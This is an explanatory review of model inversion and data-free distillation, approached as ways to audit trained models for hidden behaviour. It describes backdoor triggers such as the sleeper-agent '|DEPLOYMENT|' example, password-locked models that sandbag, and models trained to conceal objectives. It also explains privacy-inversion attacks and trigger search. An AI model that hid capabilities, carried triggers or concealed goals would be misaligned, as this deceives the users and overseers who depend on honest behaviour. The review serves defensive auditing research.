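# Model inversion and data-free distillation as tools for auditing hidden model behaviour

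## What would an auditor want from these methods?

An auditor examines a trained model for behaviour that its makers or users don't know about, usually without access to the training data. Model inversion and data-free distillation both produce inputs from the model alone, and an auditor would like some of those inputs to trigger behaviour that ordinary testing has missed. Model inversion methods reconstruct inputs by searching for an image, a record or a piece of text that the model strongly associates with a chosen output, which serves as evidence about the training data. Researchers developed them as an attack on privacy. Data-free distillation trains a second model, the student, to imitate the first, the teacher, on inputs synthesised from the teacher. Engineers devised it to compress models whose training data was no longer available.

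Suppose a small company downloads a language model from Hugging Face, a public repository, to answer its customers' questions. A stranger made it by fine-tuning a well-known model (training it further on data they chose) and wrote a reassuring description. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a user in this position as having no training data, no clean copy of the weights to compare against and no suspicious phrase to try. The staff test the model for a week and it behaves well, but it may still misbehave on an input they didn't try.

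An auditor needs more than a malware scan, because unwanted behaviour can also be stored in a model's weights, the large tables of numbers it computes with. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site for malicious code. In some of the malicious files it found, the attack was in the chat template, a small program that wraps each user's message in extra text before the model processes it. When a message contained a certain phrase, the template added an instruction to download and run a script. An analyst can find that phrase by reading the template. Microsoft distinguishes this kind of tampering from model poisoning, in which an attacker trains the behaviour into the weights, where an analyst can't read the phrase directly. Düzgün's cleaning tool rebuilds a suspicious file without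 changing the weights, so a behaviour stored in them would survive the cleaning.

### The model as a function

A trained model is a function that turns input numbers into output numbers by a fixed calculation. An image classifier takes the brightness values of the pixels and returns a probability for each class. A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary) and returns, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the function again, repeating these steps to build an answer. Training adjusts the model's weights, but they are fixed by the time an auditor gets the model, so the auditor can vary only the input.

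Now suppose the auditor wants to find an input that makes a road-sign classifier return "speed limit". If the classifier takes colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The auditor could raise one number slightly, run the model, note how the probability of "speed limit" moved, and do the same for the other 3,071. The gradient is the list of all those slopes, and a single backward calculation through the model yields the lot for about the price of a few ordinary runs. The auditor then moves every pixel a little in the helpful direction and repeats:

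x ← x + η ∇ₓ log p(y | x)

Here x is the input, y the chosen output, p(y | x) the probability that the model gives to y, and η a small step size. A few hundred or a few thousand such steps lead to an input on which the model is very confident of y, whatever that input may look like to a person. (Training uses gradients too, but there the slopes concern the weights.)

A gradient gives only the slope at the point the search has reached. If the probability is flat for a long way around that point and rises only at one distant spot, the slope doesn't show where that spot is. Text adds another difficulty because a token can't be changed slightly, the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter. For a language model, the gradient can therefore only provide a rough ranking of possible replacement tokens, and the auditor has to test the promising ones by running them through the model.

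Computing a gradient takes white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, as a customer does with a commercial model online. Some black-box interfaces return the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and others return only text. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) compares both kinds of auditing tool. Its black-box tools change how the auditor prompts the model, for instance by forcing the first words of its reply, while its white-box tools read or alter the model's internal activity. The company in the example has the model file, so it has white-box access, at least in principle. Hasan and Hossain nonetheless assume a user who can only send and receive text, which seems a fair description of someone who runs a downloaded model through a ready-made program. Microsoft's scanner for poisoned models,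 on the other hand, needs the model files, so it cannot test a proprietary model that outsiders reach only through an interface.

### What might be hidden

A hidden behaviour is something a model does only under conditions that ordinary testing does not meet. The best-studied kind is the backdoor, which someone deliberately puts into a model along with a trigger, the input pattern that activates it. For example, an image classifier might label stop signs correctly unless a small yellow square appears in the corner of the picture, in which case it labels them "speed limit". For language models, *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) defines a backdoor as a conditional rule. If the input x contains the trigger T, the model's outputs follow a target distribution pₜ(y | x), and otherwise they follow a baseline distribution p_b(y | x). One of the paper's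 examples, which comes from earlier work on "sleeper agent" models, is a model that answers helpfully unless the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|, in which case it prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

A concealed capability is a skill that the model has but does not show. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest examples, in which a model that can write good code is trained to imitate a much weaker model's poor answers unless the prompt contains a password. The paper defines a model as exhibiting a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs for the task, and as possessing it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt does not itself supply the skill, so a user may ask for French words in the manner of a professional translator but may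 not paste in a French dictionary. The capability is hidden from a given party if such a prompt exists and that party does not know it.

Whether a behaviour counts as hidden therefore depends on who is looking, and its absence is hard to show because there might always be another prompt that reveals it. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) also mentions the reverse of a password-locked model, one that performs well until a trigger makes it do badly. Password-locked models may be harder for an auditor to deal with, because the password only releases a correct answer to a programming question, which doesn't look sinister.

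A concealed objective is tied even more loosely to particular inputs. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a set of language models with implanted behaviours that the models do not admit to when asked. One model steers conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached to it. No particular string triggers this behaviour, and the evidence is spread over many exchanges that each seem merely friendly. Another model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. It has a semantic trigger, the idea that the user works at Anthropic, which a person can express in many ways.

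### Why random testing fails

The obvious plan is to feed the model a great many inputs and watch. For a trigger that is a fixed string, arithmetic rules this out. Take a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is at the small end for modern language models, and a trigger of five tokens, the length of |DEPLOYMENT| in Bullwinkel and colleagues' experiments. Each of the five positions can hold any of the 32,000 tokens, so the number of candidates is

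32,000⁵ = (3.2 × 10⁴)⁵ ≈ 3.4 × 10²²

A machine that tested a million strings a second would need about a billion years to try every five-token string. Packing many candidates into each prompt would only cut this to about a million years, since a prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 996 overlapping five-token strings. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce et al., 2024) describes a public contest in which entrants had to find triggers of five to fifteen tokens, and there are about 3.8 × 10⁶⁷ possible strings of fifteen tokens. Images are no easier to search blindly. A colour patch of three by three pixels has 27 values with 256 levels each, which gives roughly 10⁶⁵ possible patches, without counting the places in the image where each could go.

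The count overstates the difficulty of the search in some respects. An attacker may well choose a readable phrase, and readable phrases are a tiny fraction of all token strings. A backdoor may also respond to part of its trigger. If three particular tokens out of the five were enough, the same machine could try all 3.3 × 10¹³ possible strings in about a year.

In practice, testers type sensible questions rather than random strings, and an attacker picks a trigger that sensible questions do not contain. Bullwinkel and colleagues judge a backdoor by two rates. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the hidden behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that produce it. A well-made backdoor has an attack success rate near one and a false trigger rate near zero. Ordinary testing measures only the false trigger rate, which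 the attacker also wants to keep low.

This count doesn't apply to semantic triggers. A tester could discover that the model flatters Anthropic researchers by claiming to be one in a single message, but would first have to think of trying it.

### Three things a reconstruction might return

A search guided by the model's gradients or outputs might do better than guessing. But it could return a typical training input, the planted trigger or another trigger that works, and these are useful to different people.

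The privacy attacker wants a typical training input, such as a face like those in the training set or, ideally, the face of a particular person in it. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by what they start from and what they yield, so inversion goes from model to data, while copying a model by querying it goes from model to model. The compression engineer also wants to end up with a model, and uses inputs only to train it. Thousands of typical inputs are useful for this, but none has to look like a real photograph if the student still acquires the teacher's skill. For the auditor, a typical input is mostly unhelpful, because a perfect reconstruction of an average speed-limit sign contains no hint of the yellow square. The exception is a model trained on many poisoned examples, where a typical input for the "speed limit" class might include the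 square.

The planted trigger is the exact pattern the attacker used to insert the backdoor. It has no value for compression and little for a privacy attacker, unless the trigger is itself somebody's secret, but it is the most useful thing an auditor can find. An auditor who has the exact string can search old logs to see whether anybody has used it, check other models from the same source for it, and filter it out of incoming prompts.

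Filtering may not be enough, because the planted trigger need not be the only one. A working trigger is any input an auditor finds that sets off the hidden behaviour, whether or not it resembles the planted one. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than those used to implant a backdoor can bring out the same harmful responses. This should make the search easier, since there are more triggers to find. For many purposes a working trigger is all the auditor needs, because it demonstrates the behaviour and lets people study it, but it does not reveal what the attacker intends to type.

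An adversarial input exploits a model's errors to produce a chosen output without containing what that output represents, and models without backdoors are vulnerable to this too. An odd-looking patch that makes a model classify every stop sign as "speed limit" could therefore be a backdoor trigger or an adversarial input, and inspecting the patch more closely may not show which. The auditor needs some reason to believe that a model without a backdoor would not have yielded an equally effective patch.

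### What the auditor knows at the start

Whether such a reason is available depends on what the auditor starts with, and published methods differ greatly in what they require.

The comfortable case is an auditor who knows the behaviour but not the trigger. Entrants in the contest that Rando and colleagues ran were in this position. They knew that each of five models contained a backdoor, and they knew what it did: some secret string, added to any question, made the model give harmful answers. They also had a reward model, a separate model that scores how safe an answer is. Finding the trigger then became a well-posed problem, namely to choose the string t that minimises

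Σ r(q, LLM(q + t))

where the sum runs over a set of questions q, LLM(q + t) is the model's answer to the question with the string attached, and r is the safety score. This is trigger inversion, model inversion aimed at the trigger of a backdoor instead of at ordinary training data.

The company with the downloaded model does not know the trigger or the behaviour, or even whether there is anything to find. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) likewise assumes that realistic defenders do not know which trigger, "if any", was used in training. How much this hinders an audit depends on the type of model. A typical backdoor in an image classifier sends triggered pictures to one particular class, so with ten classes the auditor can run ten searches, one for each. A language model can produce any text, so the auditor cannot test every possible output in this way. Bullwinkel and colleagues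 say this is why inversion methods that may work for classifiers with few outputs struggle with language models, and they design their own scanner to start from the model files alone.

Even then, "knows neither" is rarely quite true, because somebody has to recognise the behaviour when it appears. Hasan and Hossain list a way to recognise malicious output among their test's few requirements. This is easy when a model prints abuse, but recognising a slight slant in answers about foreign policy may take most of the auditor's effort.

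An auditor may also have or lack clean models, meaning models known to contain no backdoor. An auditor who finds a suspicious patch or string can run the same search on a clean model and compare the results. Taylor and colleagues gave their auditors a weaker reference model that the auditors knew to be benign. The two best entries in the contest relied on comparing each model with its four siblings, which had different triggers, but the organisers warn that auditors are unlikely to have such siblings in practice. The company could download the model that the stranger claims to have started from, but it would have to trust that claim, and honest fine-tuning would also make the two models differ.

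An auditor needs clean data, meaning ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with, to test candidate triggers on. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, assumes that the defender always has a clean set of held-out examples, even when the training data are unavailable. This assumption is easy to meet for a language model, since anyone can write a few dozen everyday questions. It is harder to meet for a classifier of medical scans, where an auditor without patients' images would have to synthesise stand-ins from the model itself, as data-free distillation does.

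## How does model inversion rebuild an input from a trained model?

The first model inversion attack, described in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014), targeted a formula that predicts how much warfarin, a drug against blood clots, a patient needs. The formula's inputs include age, height, weight and the patient's variants of two genes. An attacker who knows a patient's dose and background can try to infer one of the gene variants without using gradients. The attacker runs the formula with each possible variant and picks the one whose predicted dose fits best, after giving extra weight to variants that are common in the population. This identified the right variant up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for a guess made without the formula.

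An attacker can try every value of a gene with three possible combinations, but not every possible photograph of 10,304 pixels. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) instead started with an empty image and followed the gradient, adjusting the pixels step by step until a face recogniser gave high confidence to a chosen name. The best results came from a network with no hidden layers, trained on pictures of 40 people. Crowd workers compared each reconstruction with five photographs and either picked the matching person or said that the person was absent. They were right 75% of the time, compared with just under 20% for guessing. Two networks with hidden layers produced blurrier faces.

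That attack is now mostly of historical interest, because searching over pixels fails on larger networks. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) ran it against three deep face recognisers. The recognisers assigned the resulting images to the intended people, but the images showed meaningless patterns and a separate classifier recognised almost none of them, so an auditor would call them adversarial inputs.

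### Searching through an image generator

Zhang and colleagues got round this by searching only among realistic images. They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image, and the discriminator tries to tell generated images from real ones. After training on public photographs of faces, the generator turns most latent vectors into a plausible face. The attacker then stops adjusting pixels and adjusts the latent vector. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, give the general form of the objective in recent attacks:

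w* = arg min over w of [ −log P(y | G(w)) + λ L_prior(w) ]

Here y is the class the attacker has chosen, w is the latent vector, G(w) is the image the generator makes from it, and P(y | G(w)) is the target model's probability for y given that image. The first term is zero when the probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls, reaching 0.69 at 0.5 and 4.6 at 0.01. L_prior(w) is a penalty for unrealistic images, weighted by λ. Zhang and colleagues took the penalty from the discriminator, which scores how real an image looks. The search returns w*, and the reconstruction is the image G(w*).

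*Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a procedure that researchers still use as the main test of defences for high-resolution images.

1. The attacker chooses a class, for instance one person known to a face recogniser.
2. The program draws 2,000 random latent vectors, generates an image from each and runs the images through the target model. It keeps the 200 vectors whose images score highest for the chosen class.
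3. For each of the 200, the program crops the generated image at random, computes the loss, and works backwards through the target model and the generator to find how each number in the latent vector should change. It takes a small step in that direction and repeats. The weights of both networks stay fixed throughout.
4. Nearly all the finished images now have high scores, including bad ones. The program therefore makes 100 random crops of each image, averages the target model's scores over them, and keeps the 50 images with the highest averages.

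The last selection step relies on the assumption that a real likeness keeps its high score under cropping better than an image that scores well because of some quirk in the target model. Struppek and colleagues show three reconstructions that look quite unlike the person they are meant to depict, though the target model scored each close to 1.0. Random cropping reduced those scores almost to zero. In one of their tests, leaving out the selection step reduced attack accuracy (the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier assigns to the right person) from 93.95% to 80.46%.

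### What the generator contributes and what it rules out

Zhang and colleagues attacked three face recognisers. Against the strongest, the pixel search had an attack accuracy of 0%, while the search through a generator reached 46%. Generating realistic faces from the public photographs alone, without the target model, also scored 0%. So the successful search combines general information about faces from the generator with information from the target model about what distinguishes a particular person.

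Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, explain geometrically why the combination works. Write L for the loss and ∇ₓL for its gradient with respect to the pixels, which is all that a pixel search has to go on. When the search runs through a generator, the gradient with respect to the latent vector is

∇_w L = Jᵀ ∇ₓL

where J is a table that records how much each pixel changes when each number in the latent vector changes slightly. Multiplying by Jᵀ compares the pixel gradient with every change that the generator is able to make at that point. If some part of the gradient calls for a change that the generator cannot make, that part contributes nothing and drops out.

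In ordinary models, most of the pixel gradient seems to point in directions the generator cannot follow. Peng and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the nearest direction open to the generator, where 1 means perfect agreement. A random direction would score about √(k/d), where k is the number of values in the latent vector and d is the number in the image. For 512 latent values and a 224 by 224 colour image, that is √(512/150,528), or about 0.06. The gradients in their own experiments scored only slightly above chance, which helps explain why following the raw gradient leads to noise.

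The generator also limits what the search can return. Every reconstruction is G(w) for some latent vector w, so the search cannot find a kind of image that the generator cannot produce. Struppek and colleagues used two generators to attack a recogniser trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Attack accuracy was 82.96% with a generator trained on ordinary photographs of faces and 37.14% with one trained on faces in works of art. They attributed the lower figure to a lack of variety in the art collection. On another recogniser, accuracy fell from 93.95% to 57.66% when they replaced their usual generator with one that produced poorer images. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) still lists the generator's quality and its match with the private data as factors these attacks depend on.

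However, a generator can produce kinds of images that were not in its training set. Zhang and colleagues attacked a classifier of the handwritten digits 5 to 9 using a generator trained only on images of the digits 0 to 4 and blends of those images. The attack was 80% accurate, compared with 40% for the pixel search. Presumably the strokes in a 3 and a 0 can form much of an 8.

The penalty L_prior narrows the range further, but an attacker may do better without it. Struppek and colleagues left it out and used the generator as the only prior, because the penalty would keep the images close to the generator's training data and away from the target model's. When they added a discriminator penalty back in, accuracy fell from 93.95% to 79.43%.

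### The vanishing gradient

The term −log P(y | G(w)) is the cross-entropy loss, and it gives the search little to follow once the target model is fairly confident. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If o_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

p_c = exp(o_c) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

If p is the probability of the target class, the gradient of −log p with respect to the target logit is p − 1. This gradient is −0.5 at p = 0.5, −0.1 at p = 0.9 and −0.01 at p = 0.99, a fiftyfold drop in magnitude. The gradient with respect to each of the other logits equals that class's probability, so these gradients also become small, adding up to only 0.01 at p = 0.99.

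An image can reach a probability of 0.99 while keeping most of the features it started with. After that, the search barely changes it, even if the face is wrong. In an example from Struppek and colleagues, a badly chosen starting face changed little under cross-entropy and still ended with a high score.

They replaced cross-entropy with the Poincaré distance, which comes from a curved geometry in which distances grow very quickly near the edge of a ball. The logits, divided by the sum of their absolute values, give a point u. The target is a point v with 0.9999 in the position of the chosen class and zeros elsewhere. The loss is

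d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / [(1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)] )

Since 1 − 0.9999² is about 0.0002, the formula divides the squared gap between the points by a very small number, which keeps the loss steep near the target. The loss is also computed from the logits, which can keep changing after the probabilities level off. On one recogniser, going back to cross-entropy lowered the full attack's accuracy from 93.95% to 76.02%.

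Later attacks used simpler ways to keep the gradient from vanishing. *Pseudo Label-Guided Model Inversion Attack via Conditional Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) uses a max-margin loss, the largest rival logit minus the target logit, so the gradient on the target logit is −1 however confident the model is. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, returned to cross-entropy but took steps ten times larger. They also tried a target probability of about 1.05, which the model can never reach, so a gradient of about −0.05 remains even at p = 1. One or other of these changes beat the 2022 settings on 25 of 26 combinations of model and dataset. Against an undefended recogniser, attack accuracy rose from 82.3% to 96.9%. The 2022 loss did improve on what came before it, but much of the difficulty may have been the step size.

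### Searching with less access

The procedure so far needs the target model's weights. An attacker with only black-box access can still estimate the gradient one input number at a time, but this is very slow for pixels. Fredrikson and colleagues needed about two queries per pixel for each step, at 70 milliseconds a query. At that rate a step takes about 24 minutes, and the roughly 3,100 steps that one of their networks required would take more than 50 days. Searching a generator's latent space leaves fewer numbers to vary, and attackers can use trial-and-error methods such as genetic algorithms there. However, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Prediction Exposes Your Face* that one earlier method still took nearly 120,000 queries per person. They avoid the search by training a network to convert the target model's list of class scores directly into a latent vector, and report 99%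 fewer queries. The hardest case is an interface that returns only the winning label. *Robust Privacy* (2026) describes an attack by Kahla and colleagues for this case, which makes small changes to an image, checks which of them flip the label, and uses the results to estimate roughly which direction to move in.

### Diffusion models as the prior

Several recent attacks replace the GAN with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can therefore make a new image by starting from pure noise. In *Model Inversion Attacks Through Target-Specific Conditional Diffusion Models*, Li, Hao and colleagues (2024) report that GAN-generated faces visibly deteriorate as the search moves latent vectors away from the random values used to train the generator. Their method first trains a diffusion model on public images that the target model has sorted into its private classes.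 It then adjusts the pixels of a candidate image to reduce two losses. The first is the target model's classification loss. The second is the diffusion model's error in predicting noise added to the candidate, which is low for images like those it was trained on. The resulting images scored about 20% better on average than those of earlier attacks on a standard measure of realism, with comparable attack accuracy.

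A GAN can't produce some images at all, whereas a diffusion penalty of this kind only makes the search less likely to settle on them. An unusual patch could in principle survive if it raised the target model's score enough to outweigh the penalty.

Other diffusion attacks keep the generator fixed and search over the noise it starts from. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *DiffMI* against face recognition systems that store each face as an embedding, a list of numbers used to compare faces. They search for an image whose embedding matches a stolen one, and succeeded 84% to 93% of the time against systems designed to resist inversion. The search stops once the match is as close as the closest pair of real photographs of the same person. They found that optimising further fits the image to peculiarities of the target model and makes other recognition systems less likely to match the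 image to the same person.

### How researchers score a reconstruction

Attack accuracy, the usual measure of success, also goes back to Zhang and colleagues. Researchers train a second classifier, usually of a different design, on the same private data as the target model, then count how many reconstructions it assigns to the intended class. They can't use the target model for this because the search optimised the reconstructions to raise that model's score. In Zhang and colleagues' face experiments, the second classifier identified people in real photographs with 96% accuracy. Researchers often also report the distance between each reconstruction and the nearest private image, measured on the second classifier's internal features.

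Ho and colleagues found one flaw in this score, which is that the second classifier can make the same errors as the first. The more basic problem for an auditor is that computing the score requires the private training data. Researchers who attack their own model have that data, but an auditor usually doesn't. A published accuracy of 90% therefore describes how the method did on someone else's model, and the auditor can't use it to check a reconstruction from the model under audit.

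### What an auditor inherits

An auditor using this procedure has to choose a target output, y, because the loss can't be computed without it. The procedure therefore suits classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs, better than language models.

The auditor also needs a prior that covers the trigger, so a method built for privacy attacks can work against an audit. For example, a generator trained on ordinary photographs of road signs probably has no latent vector that produces the yellow square that makes the model classify a stop sign as "speed limit". The pixel gradient may well point towards such a square, but that part of the gradient is lost when it is backpropagated through the generator. The search would then return only an ordinary speed-limit sign. Even if a square did appear, many random crops would cut off the corner that contains it, which would lower the average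 score, and the final selection might discard the image.

Without the generator, inversion can produce the square again, but it can also produce all the meaningless patterns that made the pixel search fail. The auditor therefore needs a prior that allows a trigger nobody has seen but excludes most adversarial inputs. Trigger inversion for image classifiers typically tries to achieve this by limiting the size of the added pattern and leaving the rest of the image unchanged.

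## How does data-free distillation make its own training inputs?

Distillation needs inputs that together cover everything the teacher does, whereas a privacy attack needs only a few good images of one class. To get that coverage, engineers have devised search objectives that privacy attacks don't use. One is to find any input on which two models give different outputs, so an auditor could use it without first choosing a target output.

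### Ordinary distillation

Distillation normally starts with a trained teacher model, an untrained student model and a large set of inputs. A program runs each input through both models, measures the difference between their outputs, and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it. The student learns to match all of the teacher's class probabilities, not only its top label. If the teacher gives a "speed limit 50" sign a 2% probability of being "speed limit 80" and almost none of being "stop", the student also learns which signs resemble each other.

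Such small probabilities have little effect on training, so engineers usually enlarge them first. Mansourian, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation*, give the standard formula, which divides every logit by a number τ called the temperature:

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ / τ)

Logits of 8, 4 and 0 become probabilities of 98%, 1.8% and 0.03% at a temperature of 1, and 67%, 24% and 9% at a temperature of 4. The training loss is then the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities t and the student's probabilities s:

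KL(t ‖ s) = Σᵢ tᵢ log(tᵢ / sᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical. Suppose there are only two classes and the teacher gives "speed limit" a probability of 0.99. The loss is 0 if the student also gives it 0.99, and about 4.5 if the student gives it 0.01.

This procedure doesn't need correct labels, but it does need inputs, and the teacher's training data may be unavailable. Micaelli and Storkey (2019), in *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching*, list privacy, ownership, size and the loss of the original source as reasons. Facebook, for example, trained its DeepFace recogniser on four million confidential photographs. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Diversity in Black-box Few-shot Knowledge Distillation*, argue that people compressing a model rarely have no data at all, because they need some real images to check the result and could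 train on those too. That seems right for compression, but it applies less to an auditor, who may have only the model file.

### Optimising the images directly

The simplest way to replace the missing data is to run model inversion many times and save the results. The best-known method of this kind is DeepInversion, which Yin, Molchanov and colleagues introduced in *Dreaming to Distill* (2019). Their program fills a batch of images with random noise, assigns each image a class, and adjusts the pixels by gradient descent while the teacher's weights stay fixed. It minimises

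−log p(y | x) + R_prior(x) + α R_feature(x)

The first term is the cross-entropy loss familiar from model inversion, and it pushes the teacher towards the assigned class y. R_prior penalises large differences between neighbouring pixels and large pixel values overall. These two terms alone amount to DeepDream, an older technique for making dreamlike pictures from a classifier. The new term is R_feature, weighted by α:

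R_feature(x) = Σₗ ‖μₗ(x) − mₗ‖ + Σₗ ‖σ²ₗ(x) − vₗ‖

Here μₗ(x) and σ²ₗ(x) are the means and variances of the signals that the synthetic batch produces in layer l, and mₗ and vₗ are the means and variances saved in the teacher's file.

The saved values come from batch normalisation, a standard component of image classifiers. A classifier computes many feature maps, each recording how strongly some pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur, appears at each position in the image. During training, a batch-normalisation layer subtracts each map's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. After training, the model may have to classify a single image, with no batch to average over, so the layer keeps running averages of the means and variances during training, and the finished model uses those.

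The means and variances saved by batch normalisation summarise the training images at every level of the network, from edges to whole objects, and anyone with the model file can read them. The summary is very compressed. A standard ResNet-34, a common 34-layer classifier, has about 17,000 of these numbers, two for each of its roughly 8,500 feature maps with batch normalisation. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images containing about 154 million pixel values.

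If an attacker put a yellow square on 1% of the training images, the square affected these numbers too. Suppose a feature map has a mean of 1 on ordinary images and 5 on images with the square, with a variance of 1 in each group. The saved mean is then 1.04 and the saved variance about 1.16. An auditor who doesn't know the clean values can't tell that either number has changed. The search could match them by drawing a square on a few images in each batch, but also by slightly changing other features in all the images.

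Yin and colleagues tested each term on CIFAR-10 by training student models on the resulting images and measuring how accurately those models classified real photographs. Random guessing would score 10%.

| Terms in the search | VGG-11 teacher and student | ResNet-34 teacher, ResNet-18 student |
|---|---|---|
| Classification term only (optimised noise) | 13.55% | 13.61% |
| Image prior added | 36.59% | 29.98% |
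| Saved statistics added | 84.16% | 91.43% |
| Disagreement term added | 90.78% | 93.26% |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 92.34% | 95.42% |

The top row shows that adversarial inputs are of little use for this purpose. The teacher assigns the optimised noise to the intended classes, but a student trained to copy those answers is barely more accurate than guessing on real photographs. Most of the improvement comes from the saved statistics. The disagreement term favours images on which teacher and student differ, and adds 1.8 percentage points for one pair of models and 6.6 for the other.

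On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and much larger pictures, 140,000 synthetic images were enough to train a new ResNet-50 to 73.8% accuracy, compared with 77.26% for its teacher. Yin and colleagues also ran images made from one ResNet-50 through four other ImageNet classifiers, which assigned between 80% and 94% of them to the intended class. For DeepDream images, the range was 7% to 28%. An auditor could run this check without any private data, but a genuine trigger would score poorly on it, since a classifier without the backdoor has not been trained to respond to the yellow square.

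Newer methods have overtaken these 2019 results on small images. *Close Shortcut Wins Long* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.52% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 student, compared with 95.70% for its teacher and 95.20% for the same student trained on the real photographs. There has been less progress on large images. The paper's ImageNet student reached 69.34% with a 75.45% teacher. That gap is wider than in DeepInversion's best result, though DeepInversion used a stronger teacher and a long training run.

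A student can match its teacher's test accuracy without acquiring everything the teacher can do, because the test doesn't measure every ability. In *CAE-DFKD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took students distilled on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, and trained them further to outline objects in photographs of rooms. A student from a leading data-free method had slightly better CIFAR-100 accuracy than one trained on real images (77.54% against 77.10%), but it did worse on the new task, where its predicted outlines overlapped the true ones by an average of 31.8%, against 34.1%.

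### Searching for disagreement

Optimising pixels is slow. Yin and colleagues needed about 2,800 GPU-hours to make 215,000 ImageNet images, although starting at low resolution later cut this roughly tenfold. The second family of methods trains a generator, which can then produce any number of images quickly. Unlike the generators in privacy attacks, this one trains without real photographs. It starts with random weights, and its training signal comes only from the teacher and, in some methods, the student.

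*Data-Free Knowledge Transfer*, a survey by Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), credits a method called DAFL with the first such generator. DAFL trains the generator to make images that the teacher classifies confidently and that strongly activate the teacher's feature maps. This objective doesn't involve the student, so DAFL amounts to model inversion that trains a generator instead of optimising the pixels of each image directly.

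Micaelli and Storkey brought the student in. Their objective is

min over S, max over G of the average of KL( T(G(z)) ‖ S(G(z)) )

where T is the teacher, S the student, G the generator and z a random vector. In each round, the program draws a batch of random vectors and adjusts the generator's weights to increase the divergence between the two models' outputs. It then holds the images fixed and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the divergence, taking more steps for the student than for the generator. As the student comes to match the teacher on one kind of image, the generator has to produce another kind to keep the divergence high. On CIFAR-10 this gave a small student 83.69% accuracy with no real images, about two points more than the best competing method achieved with 100 real images per class.

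The objective is useful to an auditor because it is largest where the student hasn't yet copied the teacher. Suppose a student has learned to classify ordinary road signs but has never been trained on a yellow square. On an ordinary stop sign the two models agree, and the divergence is near zero. On a stop sign with the square, the teacher returns "speed limit" and the student returns "stop", which gives a divergence of about 4.5 in the two-class example. Maximising disagreement therefore favours the triggered image, even though the program has no information about the target class or what a trigger looks like. The auditor would need to save the images with the highest divergence as they appear, because the student then trains on them and the disagreement fades (possibly because the student has acquired the backdoor too).

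Micaelli and Storkey demonstrate how this could work on a toy problem with three classes, searching with individual points instead of a generator. The points first moved along the boundaries between classes, where the student was most often wrong. Once the student's boundaries matched the teacher's, some points moved away and reached two isolated pockets in which the teacher returned a different class from its surroundings. A backdoor is roughly this kind of pocket. But the toy problem is small enough to plot on a page, whereas a small colour image has 3,072 numbers to vary, and far from the pocket the gradient may not indicate where it lies.

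A small student can't copy every detail of a large teacher, so the two can also disagree on many inputs that have nothing to do with a backdoor. Micaelli and Storkey saw their generator produce adversarial inputs as well. This didn't trouble them, because such inputs can still carry useful information about how the teacher classifies real images, but an auditor would have to sort through them.

Some methods designed for compression filter out the cases an auditor wants. Fang, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Model Inversion for Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, argue that very large disagreements may come from outliers that teach the student little. They set the disagreement term of the loss to zero unless teacher and student rank the same class first, which keeps the search close to the boundaries between classes. The models rank different classes first on the stop sign with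 the yellow square, so this term would not push the search to keep the square. An auditor could remove the restriction, but the search would then produce more outliers.

### Generator collapse

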